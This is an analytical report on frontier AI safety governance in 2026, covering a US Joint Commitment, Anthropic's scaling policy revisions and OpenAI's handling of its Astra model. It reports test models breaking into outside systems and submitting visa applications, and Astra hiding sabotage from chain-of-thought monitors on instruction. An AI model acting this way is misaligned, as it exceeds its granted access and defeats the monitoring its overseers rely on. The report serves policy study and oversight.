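Because the framework is secret, it is almost impossible to measure how long it lasts. If a company released a model without offering it for review, outsiders could not tell whether the framework covered that model or whether the framework's threshold was out of date. The undisclosed text of the 2015 cyber agreement between Obama and Xi caused a similar difficulty. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favours stricter rules, complained that a rulebook meant to protect the public does not work if only technology companies know its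 contents. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally opposes heavy regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

Thierer has a point. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes how, days after the June order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. That gives other companies a strong reason to volunteer. If developers keep submitting their models, they may be doing so more from fear of the government's other powers than because of the framework.

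### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that models under test had got into other organisations' computer systems. On 29 September Trump signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft, two of the original 2023 signatories, did not sign.

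The agreement calls for companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of controls. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes much of the text, and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarises all four layers. The agreement gave no dates. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the companies agreed on some only nine weeks later, at a meeting with the White House.

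| Layer | Promise of 29 September | Dates announced on 3 December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that they do not hack or access systems in unintended ways | Publish a roadmap by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
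| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026, with no date for finishing the work |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the teams and auditors, and see that the company fixes problems | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The text fills about one page, and press accounts of it mention no review clause. The closest provision is a promise to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The first layer names cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, but it sets no capability level that would trigger further duties. The auditor reports to the company's own board, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish the findings, so outsiders would have as much trouble seeing them as Wang and colleagues had with model security. Outside auditing would still be an advance on the 2023 promises, under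 which each company judged its own compliance.

Like the UN's norm on critical infrastructure, the clause on hacking prohibits a result, whatever technique produces it. It faced a real test from the day of signing, because models had already done what it forbids. However, the word "unintended" leaves room for argument. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that a new White House task force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, which may or may not count as accessing a system in an unintended way.

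Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, but the White House had announced no means of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, presented the agreement as proof that companies were accepting responsibility. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has called for slower development, told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said much the same. Londono, of the libertarian Cato Institute, called the agreement a positive step in many ways but said it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered (2026, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*).

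Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, rejected the approach and argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce the danger. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had ignored staff warnings about security months before the company's models broke into outside systems. Internal controls depend on executives acting on such warnings. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites a September poll in which 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

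Since then, the White House's AI task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, has become something like a monitor for the agreement. It adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle advanced AI (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). Jay Clayton, the intelligence director, chairs the task force and runs a working group on the agreement with the national cyber director. Another member is building a system for companies to report hacks, breaches and similar incidents to the government. The task force has warned companies that it will not tolerate late reports, but it discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting.

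LaCasse points out in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that it is unclear what will happen to a company that misses one of the new dates. The deadlines for hiring an auditor and publishing a roadmap are the easiest to check, because each task is either done by 31 December or not. The Seoul deadline worked the same way, and eight of the 20 signatories missed it. The record should be better this time because there are only six companies, all in regular contact with the White House.

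Companies have meanwhile kept making vaguer promises. In early December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the signatories of the Dumfries House Principles, ten statements that grew out of a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland. They call for AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design" and remains under human control. Because the wording is so general, almost no single act would clearly contradict it, and the principles could last for decades without restraining anyone.

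The Joint Commitment may not last as long. Its text says that laws or regulations might eventually replace it, and AI safety will be on the agenda of the new Congress in January 2027, though Trump still opposes federal legislation. At the commitment's signing, House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technical advances had helped make a House task force's December 2024 proposals on AI obsolete.

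## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the end of its pause commitment

Eight months before the Seoul summit, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to stop work on any model that it could not make safe enough. The policy was the first frontier safety framework that any company published. Anthropic gave up the promise on 24 February 2026, after 29 months, without ever having to act on it. It kept the safeguards it had already built and began to publish more about the risks of its models.

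### Safety levels and the promise to pause

In September 2023, language models did little more than chat. In the post announcing its rewritten policy, Anthropic (2026) recalled that it had wanted rules for dangers that did not exist yet but could emerge quickly. It settled on if-then commitments, which required the company to introduce stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain capability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

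Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories. ASL-2 applied to the models of the time. ASL-3 required better security against theft of a model's weights and stronger barriers to misuse. These barriers came to include classifiers, programs that check users' questions and the model's answers to block dangerous material. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it knew more about what models at those levels could do.

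Under the policy, Anthropic would pause if a model was about to reach the next level and the safeguards were not ready. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in London, quotes Anthropic's own description of the policy. In that description, the company publicly promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe until it had measures to keep the risks acceptable.

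The trigger for stricter safeguards worked once, in May 2025, when Anthropic could not tell whether Claude Opus 4 had passed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons and applied ASL-3 as a precaution. The safeguards were ready, so it did not need to pause. But eight days earlier, Anthropic had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required safeguards to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic reasoned that would-be weapon makers were more likely to trick a model into helping them than to steal it. That is plausible, but changing the standard about a week before having to meet it invites suspicion.

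### Eight versions in 32 months

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public history of the policy, which listed eight versions by July 2026.

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Safety levels and the commitment to pause |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | New threshold for AI research; less frequent testing; wider exception for competitors' conduct |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes; AI research threshold split in two |
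| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Narrower ASL-3 security standard |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Pause commitment dropped; risk reports and a roadmap added |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer definition of the AI research threshold |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | More power over outside reviews for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons |

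The commitment to pause lasted 889 days, or about 29 months. If every loosening counts as formal weakening, the policy as a whole went less than 13 months before version 2.0 weakened it. That version extended the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six. It also downgraded a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own, so that reaching it would prompt more tests instead of stricter safeguards.

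Anthropic said the three-month interval had led its staff to rush the tests. It also admitted that it had not fully followed the first version of the policy. For example, one round of tests finished three days late, and some tests did not use basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. These lapses were too small to count as a serious breach, and outsiders would probably not have found them if Anthropic had not disclosed them.

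### What version 3.0 changed

| Subject | Before | From February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards | Delay only under certain conditions concerning competitors |
| Security against theft by states | Required at a future level | Recommended for the whole industry |
| AI research | Written case that risks are acceptable, once a model can do an entry-level researcher's job | Higher threshold, with the written case only recommended |
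| Future safeguards | Set out for two levels ahead | Set out for the next level only |

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company would still delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk. Anthropic has no duty to delay if several companies are equally advanced and one of them is careless, which seems the most likely situation. Version 3.1 adds that Anthropic may pause whenever it thinks best, which it could do without any policy.

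Anthropic now recommends that the industry meet level 4 on a security scale devised by RAND, the American research organisation, for models that could help create new kinds of biological weapons or greatly speed up research. This level is meant to stop state-level attackers from stealing a model's weights. Anthropic does not promise to reach it alone.

The change to the AI research threshold is harder to defend because of its timing. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower research threshold, but that it was getting harder to rule out with confidence that a model had done so. Two weeks later it removed that threshold. The remaining threshold applied to a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Embryologists also relaxed the 14-day limit once their experiments came close to it, but they took five years.

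Version 3.0 also added a category for sabotage by AI systems, such as a model that interferes with the training of its successors. It dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from the list of risks and no longer mentioned cyber operations, which earlier versions had only kept under assessment. A few months later, Anthropic was among the companies whose test models broke into other organisations' systems.

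### What Anthropic kept and added

Anthropic promised to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do, but it may not have fully maintained them even before it rewrote the policy. A blogger's analysis, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points to the company's disclosure of an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier. The disclosure also supports the case for the new risk reports, since few outsiders could have discovered such a gap.

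Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months. The report must describe the dangers of Anthropic's models, including some it uses only internally, and explain why the company thinks the benefits justify them. If the case for going ahead rests largely on the risks that competitors already pose, the board and the trust must approve the report. The first report came out with version 3.0 of the policy, and the second came out in mid-August 2026, within the time allowed. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, had doubted that the reports would be useful but changed his mind because they contained so much new information. According to his *Anthropic Risk Report*, the August report discusses an episode in which unmonitored AI agents had access to sensitive resources.

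The other addition is a roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic calls public goals rather than hard commitments. By April 2026, Anthropic had met two of them: it had launched its "moonshot" security research projects and finished an internal report on data retention. It could complete both tasks on its own within weeks, so they are little evidence of whether it will meet the harder goals.

### Anthropic's case for dropping the pause

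Anthropic mainly argues that the danger depends on what every leading developer does. If it stopped while others continued with weaker protections, it says, the least careful companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose influence and the ability to do useful safety research. Williams and Freund agree that the problem is real, but it already existed in 2023, when Anthropic made the commitment. The company hoped then that governments would be coordinating safeguards by the time its models reached the higher levels. Instead, governments prioritized growth and competitiveness.

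Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause because keeping it might become too great a burden, though it acknowledged in the new policy that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. A pause might have helped with the underlying problem. Williams and Freund think it would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and could have pushed others to act. They expect much less reaction to a report in which the company admits a model is too risky but defends releasing it.

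Later events complicate the argument that restraint by one company only helps its rivals. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) says that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some training to improve safety after the break-ins of summer 2026. This was much less than a pause, but it suggests that a scare can lead competitors to slow down at about the same time, even when neither is required to.

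Another argument for the change is that companies have an incentive not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold if doing so would trigger an expensive pause. Unclear test results make it easier to conclude that the model falls just short, and Anthropic found that its tests were often unclear. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory trials took so much time that more powerful models were available before they ended.

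Anthropic did apply ASL-3 under uncertainty in 2025, when the burden was tolerable. It had not faced the same choice when the burden would be ruinous, so the record is consistent with Anthropic's argument but doesn't prove it. A company could also remove the temptation by letting an outside body decide when it has crossed a threshold, but Version 3.0 leaves that decision with Anthropic. It also keeps a weaker form of the same incentive, because Anthropic has to commission a full outside review only if it judges both that a model is highly capable and that it has significantly redacted the public report.

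Anthropic's third reason was feasibility. According to RAND, its highest security level, meant to resist the most capable state attackers, is "currently not possible", and reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its own higher levels to be easy to meet, but it said this would defeat the policy's purpose.

Williams and Freund at first disliked the rewrite but came to view it more favourably after studying it. They think it is better for a company to be honest about what it will do than to leave in place a promise it would break, and they value the risk reports and the roadmap. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. If other informed observers also doubted it, the promise probably restrained Anthropic less than its wording suggested.

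They still have several objections. Anthropic let people believe the pause was firmer than it was, so some now trust its other promises less. Companies that copied its framework may copy its retreat without adopting the new reporting. Anthropic could also easily have promised more, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or board approval for the most capable models. And it still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

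Nathan Calvin, an AI safety campaigner, listed the policy's rewrite among the actions that made him question what Anthropic stands for. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), chief executive Dario Amodei replied in October 2026 that the company needed the flexibility. Amodei also listed safety measures that had cost the company money, including strict filters on biology and support for California's frontier AI law. These measures are evidence that Anthropic accepts some costs for safety, but they do not replace a published rule about when it would pause.

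Capability and politics both contributed to the end of the pause commitment. Models were approaching levels at which keeping it would have become burdensome, and no regulation yet imposed the same burden on competitors. The new wording came two weeks after Anthropic's admission about the research threshold, which suggests that the models' growing capability determined the timing.

### The competitor clause, from footnote to principle

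The first version of the policy already had an exception for competitors, but Anthropic could hardly ever have used it. The exception applied in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. Even then, Anthropic would loosen its restrictions only in consultation with governments.

Version 2.0 widened the exception in October 2024. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The exception was still in a footnote, but it made the pause commitment conditional 16 months before Anthropic dropped it.

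Before version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic promised strong safeguards but reserved the right to lower them if competitors were lax. It now promises weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. It also promises to make a significant effort to match any better safeguard that a competitor adopts at similar cost, though it will not necessarily delay a model to do so.

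Other companies have similar provisions. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examined the frameworks that 13 organisations had published by October 2025. At least six of the organisations (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) explicitly or implicitly judged risk against what other companies' models already made possible. The evidence is weaker for Microsoft and Amazon, which mainly compare their models with publicly available tools and information.

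The reasoning behind such clauses is that if a terrorist can already get help from a rival's unguarded model, a company achieves little by guarding its own. Williams and colleagues explain why this reasoning often fails. For it to hold, the company would have to know how capable the rival's model is and how good its safeguards are, but companies struggle to measure these even for their own models. The terrorist would have to know about the rival's model and be able to switch to it easily. And the two models together would have to be no more useful to the terrorist than one alone.

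The reasoning is even weaker for other dangers. If a chatbot sometimes gives harmful medical advice, a second careless chatbot exposes more people to it. If an unsafe model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, adding a second model with the same independent risk raises the chance that at least one escapes to nearly 2%.

Standards could also slip gradually. If six companies in turn each accepted 10% more risk than the one before, no single step would look serious, but the last company would accept 77% more risk than the original level (1.1⁶ ≈ 1.77). Williams and colleagues note that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules by pointing out that a competitor had killed more passengers.

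### Four companies and their pause pledges

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause on their own if their models approached danger thresholds. Reviewers said these changes had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey that five companies answered. The evidence ran up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic came first with a C+. The grades are averages of the experts' personal judgements, and the institute keeps the individual scores private. Anyone can compare the texts of a company's pledge to check the narrower question of whether the company loosened it.

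The institute is not neutral, since it organised the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* adds that several reviewers share the institute's concerns about advanced AI. One of them, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said that companies now plan to release systems even when doing so is demonstrably unsafe. That is a harsh reading of Anthropic's policy, though the company allows itself to proceed with a model it considers dangerous if it publishes its reasons.

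The finding is plainly right for Anthropic. OpenAI added its competitor clause in April 2025. Google DeepMind's record is more mixed. Its first framework, in May 2024, provided for pausing development or deployment, or taking other protective steps, if a model reached a warning level before safeguards were ready, and it did not mention competitors. In February 2025 the company added that its use of the safeguards might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

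Anthropic removed that sentence in September 2025 but kept the idea. It may still lower security for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security, and it says some safeguards are much less valuable unless the whole industry adopts them. So "weakened" is a fair description, although the latest of these revisions partly strengthened the policy.

The finding is hardest to confirm for Meta. Under its February 2025 framework, Meta would stop work on a model that reached "critical" risk, but a model reached that level only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". If two companies had models that could give the same help, neither model would count as critical. Meta's pledge was therefore weak from the start, and its 2025 wording is not evidence of a later retreat. Meta has since published a fuller framework, but the institute's summary does not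 identify which change in it loosened the pledge.

### Do outside reviews add anything?

The evaluation group METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments since October 2025. Anthropic arranged these early reviews voluntarily, and in February 2026 it judged that the policy did not yet require a review for its models. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers the first risk report, METR agreed that the danger of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish this, so it relied partly on its own tests.

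*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed whether Anthropic's models might cause catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but they based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough, rather than on the company's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

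The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is the best evidence that outside review is worth having, because a careful reader of the public report alone would have been too reassured. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments.

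Anthropic has since given METR more access. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR staff can use internal tools almost as freely as the company's own risk team, and that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic can still remove confidential facts, and for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and say what kinds of evidence were missing, but readers cannot check much of the reasoning.

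METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier. This suggests that models may soon reach the higher main research threshold Anthropic adopted in February. It does not prove that one already has, because more chips and staff also speed up development and the threshold concerns only what AI contributes.

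*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic to check it. Some METR staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and the group shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges adds that METR is small and has only the authority Anthropic gives it. The published criticisms suggest that METR can be candid despite those ties. The objection about authority is stronger, because METR can say publicly that Anthropic's evidence is inadequate but cannot make the company delay a model. Since February 2026, Anthropic has had no general commitment to delay models itself.

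## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the first model to reach its highest threshold

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra, a model it was developing, might have reached "Critical" cyber capability, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. At the time, OpenAI still had a published commitment to hold back dangerous models. It tightened security and monitoring, and released Astra 27 days later. However, OpenAI itself decided when its safeguards were good enough, and some of that summer's slowdown had another cause.

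### What "Critical" required in 2023 and 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated the risk from a model as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. Each model received one rating without safeguards and another with them. Only models that rated "high" or below with safeguards could "be developed further", although OpenAI could still work on making a critical model safer. OpenAI could release a model only if its rating with safeguards was "medium" or below.

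The document included an example much like the events of 2026. In this hypothetical, OpenAI forecasts that a model will reach Critical cyber capability within six months. OpenAI stops training the model until it has safeguards that bring the rating back to "high". Outside auditors, if OpenAI can find qualified ones, confirm that the safeguards do this before the model crosses the threshold.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced these rules on 15 April 2025. For a Critical model, OpenAI must now "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls" that would meet a Critical standard. The framework also requires safeguards during development that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

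| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Developing a Critical model | Safeguards must bring the rating back to "high" or below | OpenAI must specify a Critical standard, and safeguards must sufficiently minimise the risk |
| Releasing a model | Rating of "medium" or below with safeguards | Safeguards must sufficiently minimise the risk |
| Outside checks | Independent audits of tests and safeguards, as often as OpenAI chose | Outside testing when OpenAI thinks a release warrants it |
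| Competitors' conduct | No provision | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without them |
| Persuasion | One of the four areas | Removed |

OpenAI dropped the second rating because it had come to think that rerunning capability tests on a safeguarded model was a flawed way to judge the safeguards. This is reasonable, since a model that refuses every test question may still help someone who finds a way around the refusals. But "sufficiently minimize" is vaguer than a rating on a four-step scale. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the revision, found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for safeguards against misuse at the High level, one below Critical. OpenAI had not yet written a standard for Critical models.

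The changes to the rules on releases, audits and competitors' conduct came just under 16 months after the framework appeared, and they count as formal weakening. The duty to hold back Critical models remained, but in a new form.

OpenAI also changed the definition of Critical for cybersecurity, in this case making the framework stricter. Under the 2025 definition, a model is Critical if it can, without human help, produce working zero-day exploits of every severity against "many" important systems that have strong defences, which OpenAI calls "hardened". A zero-day exploit is an attack on a software flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about. A model also qualifies if, starting from no more than a general goal, it can plan a new kind of cyberattack on a well-defended target and carry it out from start to finish.

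The 2023 version required exploits "across all software projects", which perhaps no model could ever achieve. The revision changed "all" to "many", which made it more likely that a model would one day reach the threshold.

### From the first warning to release

During a test in July 2026, an OpenAI research model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. The pause lasted two weeks and covered its latest models, including Astra.

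On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gave the first public warning about Astra. The company had concluded the night before, based on tests over the previous few days and the views of experts, that it could not rule out Critical capability. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had released its first model at the High level for cybersecurity that February, so its models may have moved from High to Critical in about six months.

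OpenAI announced the two-week pause on 18 August and said its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August. On 1 September, the company confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical, and it released the model on 3 September.

OpenAI's best evidence came from experiments in which human experts supervised Astra but gave it no ideas. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and an operating system and turned them into working attacks. The browser work took about 41 hours, including 12 to adapt the attack to the official release, and the operating system work took less than 12.

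Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in attacking real software and hardware set by Irregular, an outside security laboratory, while OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Because the definition of the highest threshold depends on hardened targets, OpenAI could have cited this result as a reason to keep Astra at High, but it chose the stricter classification.

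### Which measures the threshold caused

The framework may have prompted the two-week pause. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing at this threshold, and that the company had never before paused any development over safety. OpenAI also told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

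The company's own documents point more to the incident as the reason for the slowdown. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), posted on 18 August, gave both the break-in and the evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down. By 1 September, the company was saying that it had paused in response to the break-in and that the pause gave it time to secure its training systems. The system card also puts the incident first: OpenAI tightened its controls after the incident, found soon afterwards that Astra might be Critical, and then tightened them further.

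| Measure | Main reason |
|---|---|
| Stopping research runs that could execute code or use the internet | The incident |
| Pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks | The incident |
| Holding back the largest training run until 28 August | Both |
| Pausing any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules | The threshold |
| Monitoring all use of Astra with tools, as well as its training and testing | The threshold |
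| Limiting who could use Astra's most advanced cyber abilities | The threshold |

Work on Astra could continue if it met stricter controls, which OpenAI announced within a day of concluding that the model might be Critical. The framework's 2025 wording requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. If the new controls counted as those safeguards, a full halt would have lasted less than a day.

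The rules did delay other work. Eleven days after the warning, OpenAI still had what it called a significant number of Astra workloads paused until it could move them to more secure systems.

### What OpenAI paid and what it built

OpenAI said the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its most advanced research, but did not say how much money they cost. It estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, called this "a fifth of the machine". That overstates it, because the estimate covers only the monitored models and not the rest of OpenAI's computing.

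Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much the slowdown delayed Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the timing of the release was already unclear when OpenAI announced the slowdown. Astra came out 27 days after the warning, but some of that time might have passed even without the slowdown.

To safeguard Astra, OpenAI encrypted stored copies of the model and separated risky research from the internet and its other networks. It also trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably. In tests with prompts designed to bypass refusals on cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Automated monitors look for misuse and unauthorised actions, and can stop the model. At first only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work, with vetted defenders to follow. OpenAI warned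 that these checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

OpenAI disclosed a weakness in the monitoring. Some of the monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, and Astra controls what it writes there much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When the UK AI Security Institute asked both models to follow a set constraint on their reasoning, Astra did so in 93% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 48%. In some of OpenAI's own tests, Astra hid sabotage from monitors when researchers told it to. OpenAI released Astra anyway, partly because in other tests it had been less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety rules.

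### Who judged that the safeguards were enough

Several outside organisations tested Astra before its release. Irregular measured its cyber abilities, and SecureBio, a nonprofit, tested its knowledge of biology and some of the safeguards against misusing it. Four private firms tried to break through the safeguards and found no method that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure. The UK institute examined how easily monitors could follow the model's reasoning, but had limited time and could not finish its tests of Astra as an agent. It drew no conclusion about whether monitoring would work overall.

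These organisations supplied evidence, but OpenAI made the decision. Its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of its own staff, recommended the release, and its leadership determined that the safeguards were sufficient. Under the 2025 framework, the leadership appoints the panel's members and can act without the panel's advice. A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily" informed the administration that it planned to delay the release.

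Some of OpenAI's safety duties are now legal requirements. The Frontier Governance Framework, a separate document from May, set out how the company would meet Californian and European rules (OpenAI, 2026). It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of OpenAI's approach and said that some of the company's internal practices went beyond the law.

### A trigger that worked, or one that OpenAI controlled?

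There are good reasons to think the trigger worked. OpenAI warned the public the day after concluding that it could not rule out Critical capability, although it could have waited for firmer results, and it immediately put stricter conditions on Astra. Anthropic did much the same in May 2025, when it applied its ASL-3 safeguards to a model whose abilities it was unsure about. Both companies followed a voluntary rule on uncertain evidence, at some disadvantage to themselves. A desire for publicity does not explain why OpenAI paused so much internal work, even though publicity about a model's power may attract customers.

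Sceptics can answer that OpenAI controlled every step. It wrote the threshold and chose most of the tests. It didn't work out what a Critical model needed until it seemed to have one, and it then decided that it had done enough. It confirmed that Astra was Critical in the same post in which it declared the safeguards sufficient for release, so it never publicly classed a model as Critical while admitting that its safeguards were inadequate.

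The slowdown also resembled what companies did without such a trigger. Anthropic, which in February had dropped its general commitment to pause, reported that it too had slowed some training after the summer's break-ins. In August it had said that its guardrails already prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The same report noted that neither company was stopping.

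The threshold probably changed how OpenAI developed Astra, because several of the stricter conditions applied specifically to Astra and began on the day of the warning. The case is much weaker evidence that OpenAI would hold back a model for long, because it could build these safeguards itself in a few weeks. A harder test would be a Critical model that needed another year of work while competitors released similar ones. The framework's competitor clause might then let OpenAI lower its safeguards.

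### The revision that has not appeared

In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical, but it made no such update. When it classified Astra in September 2026, it used the 2025 definition, and the framework still described safeguards in detail only for High models.

On 18 August OpenAI said it would "evolve" the framework to bring its new safeguards together across training and release, but set no date. It does not appear to have published a new version by early December. The 2025 text promises a review at least once a year, but a review need not lead to any change or announcement, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI did one in spring 2026.

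OpenAI missed an expectation, which is less serious than breaking a promise, and it had good reason to work on the safeguards before the document. But because of the delay, few people outside the company will be able to tell if its next Critical model gets weaker protection than Astra. OpenAI's account of the safeguards it considered sufficient for Astra is spread over several blog posts, the system card and an internal report, parts of which it keeps secret so as not to help attackers.

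### Tests and judgement compared with a single number

OpenAI's threshold has aged better than the old export limits on computer speed, which ordinary machines soon exceeded. It describes what a model can do, so it still applies if developers find ways to build an equally dangerous model with less computing power. It also rises as defences improve. If software companies use AI to remove most of the flaws in their products, "hardened" systems will be harder to attack than they were in 2026, and a model will have to be more capable than Astra to reach the threshold.

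The tests behind the threshold go out of date much faster than its wording, so someone has to keep writing new ones for the threshold to work. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into attacks, even at its lowest reasoning level. The score may be too high, since the model seems to have learned about some of the flaws during training. OpenAI built a new version of the test from recently disclosed flaws, and retired two older cyber tests because its models had mastered them.

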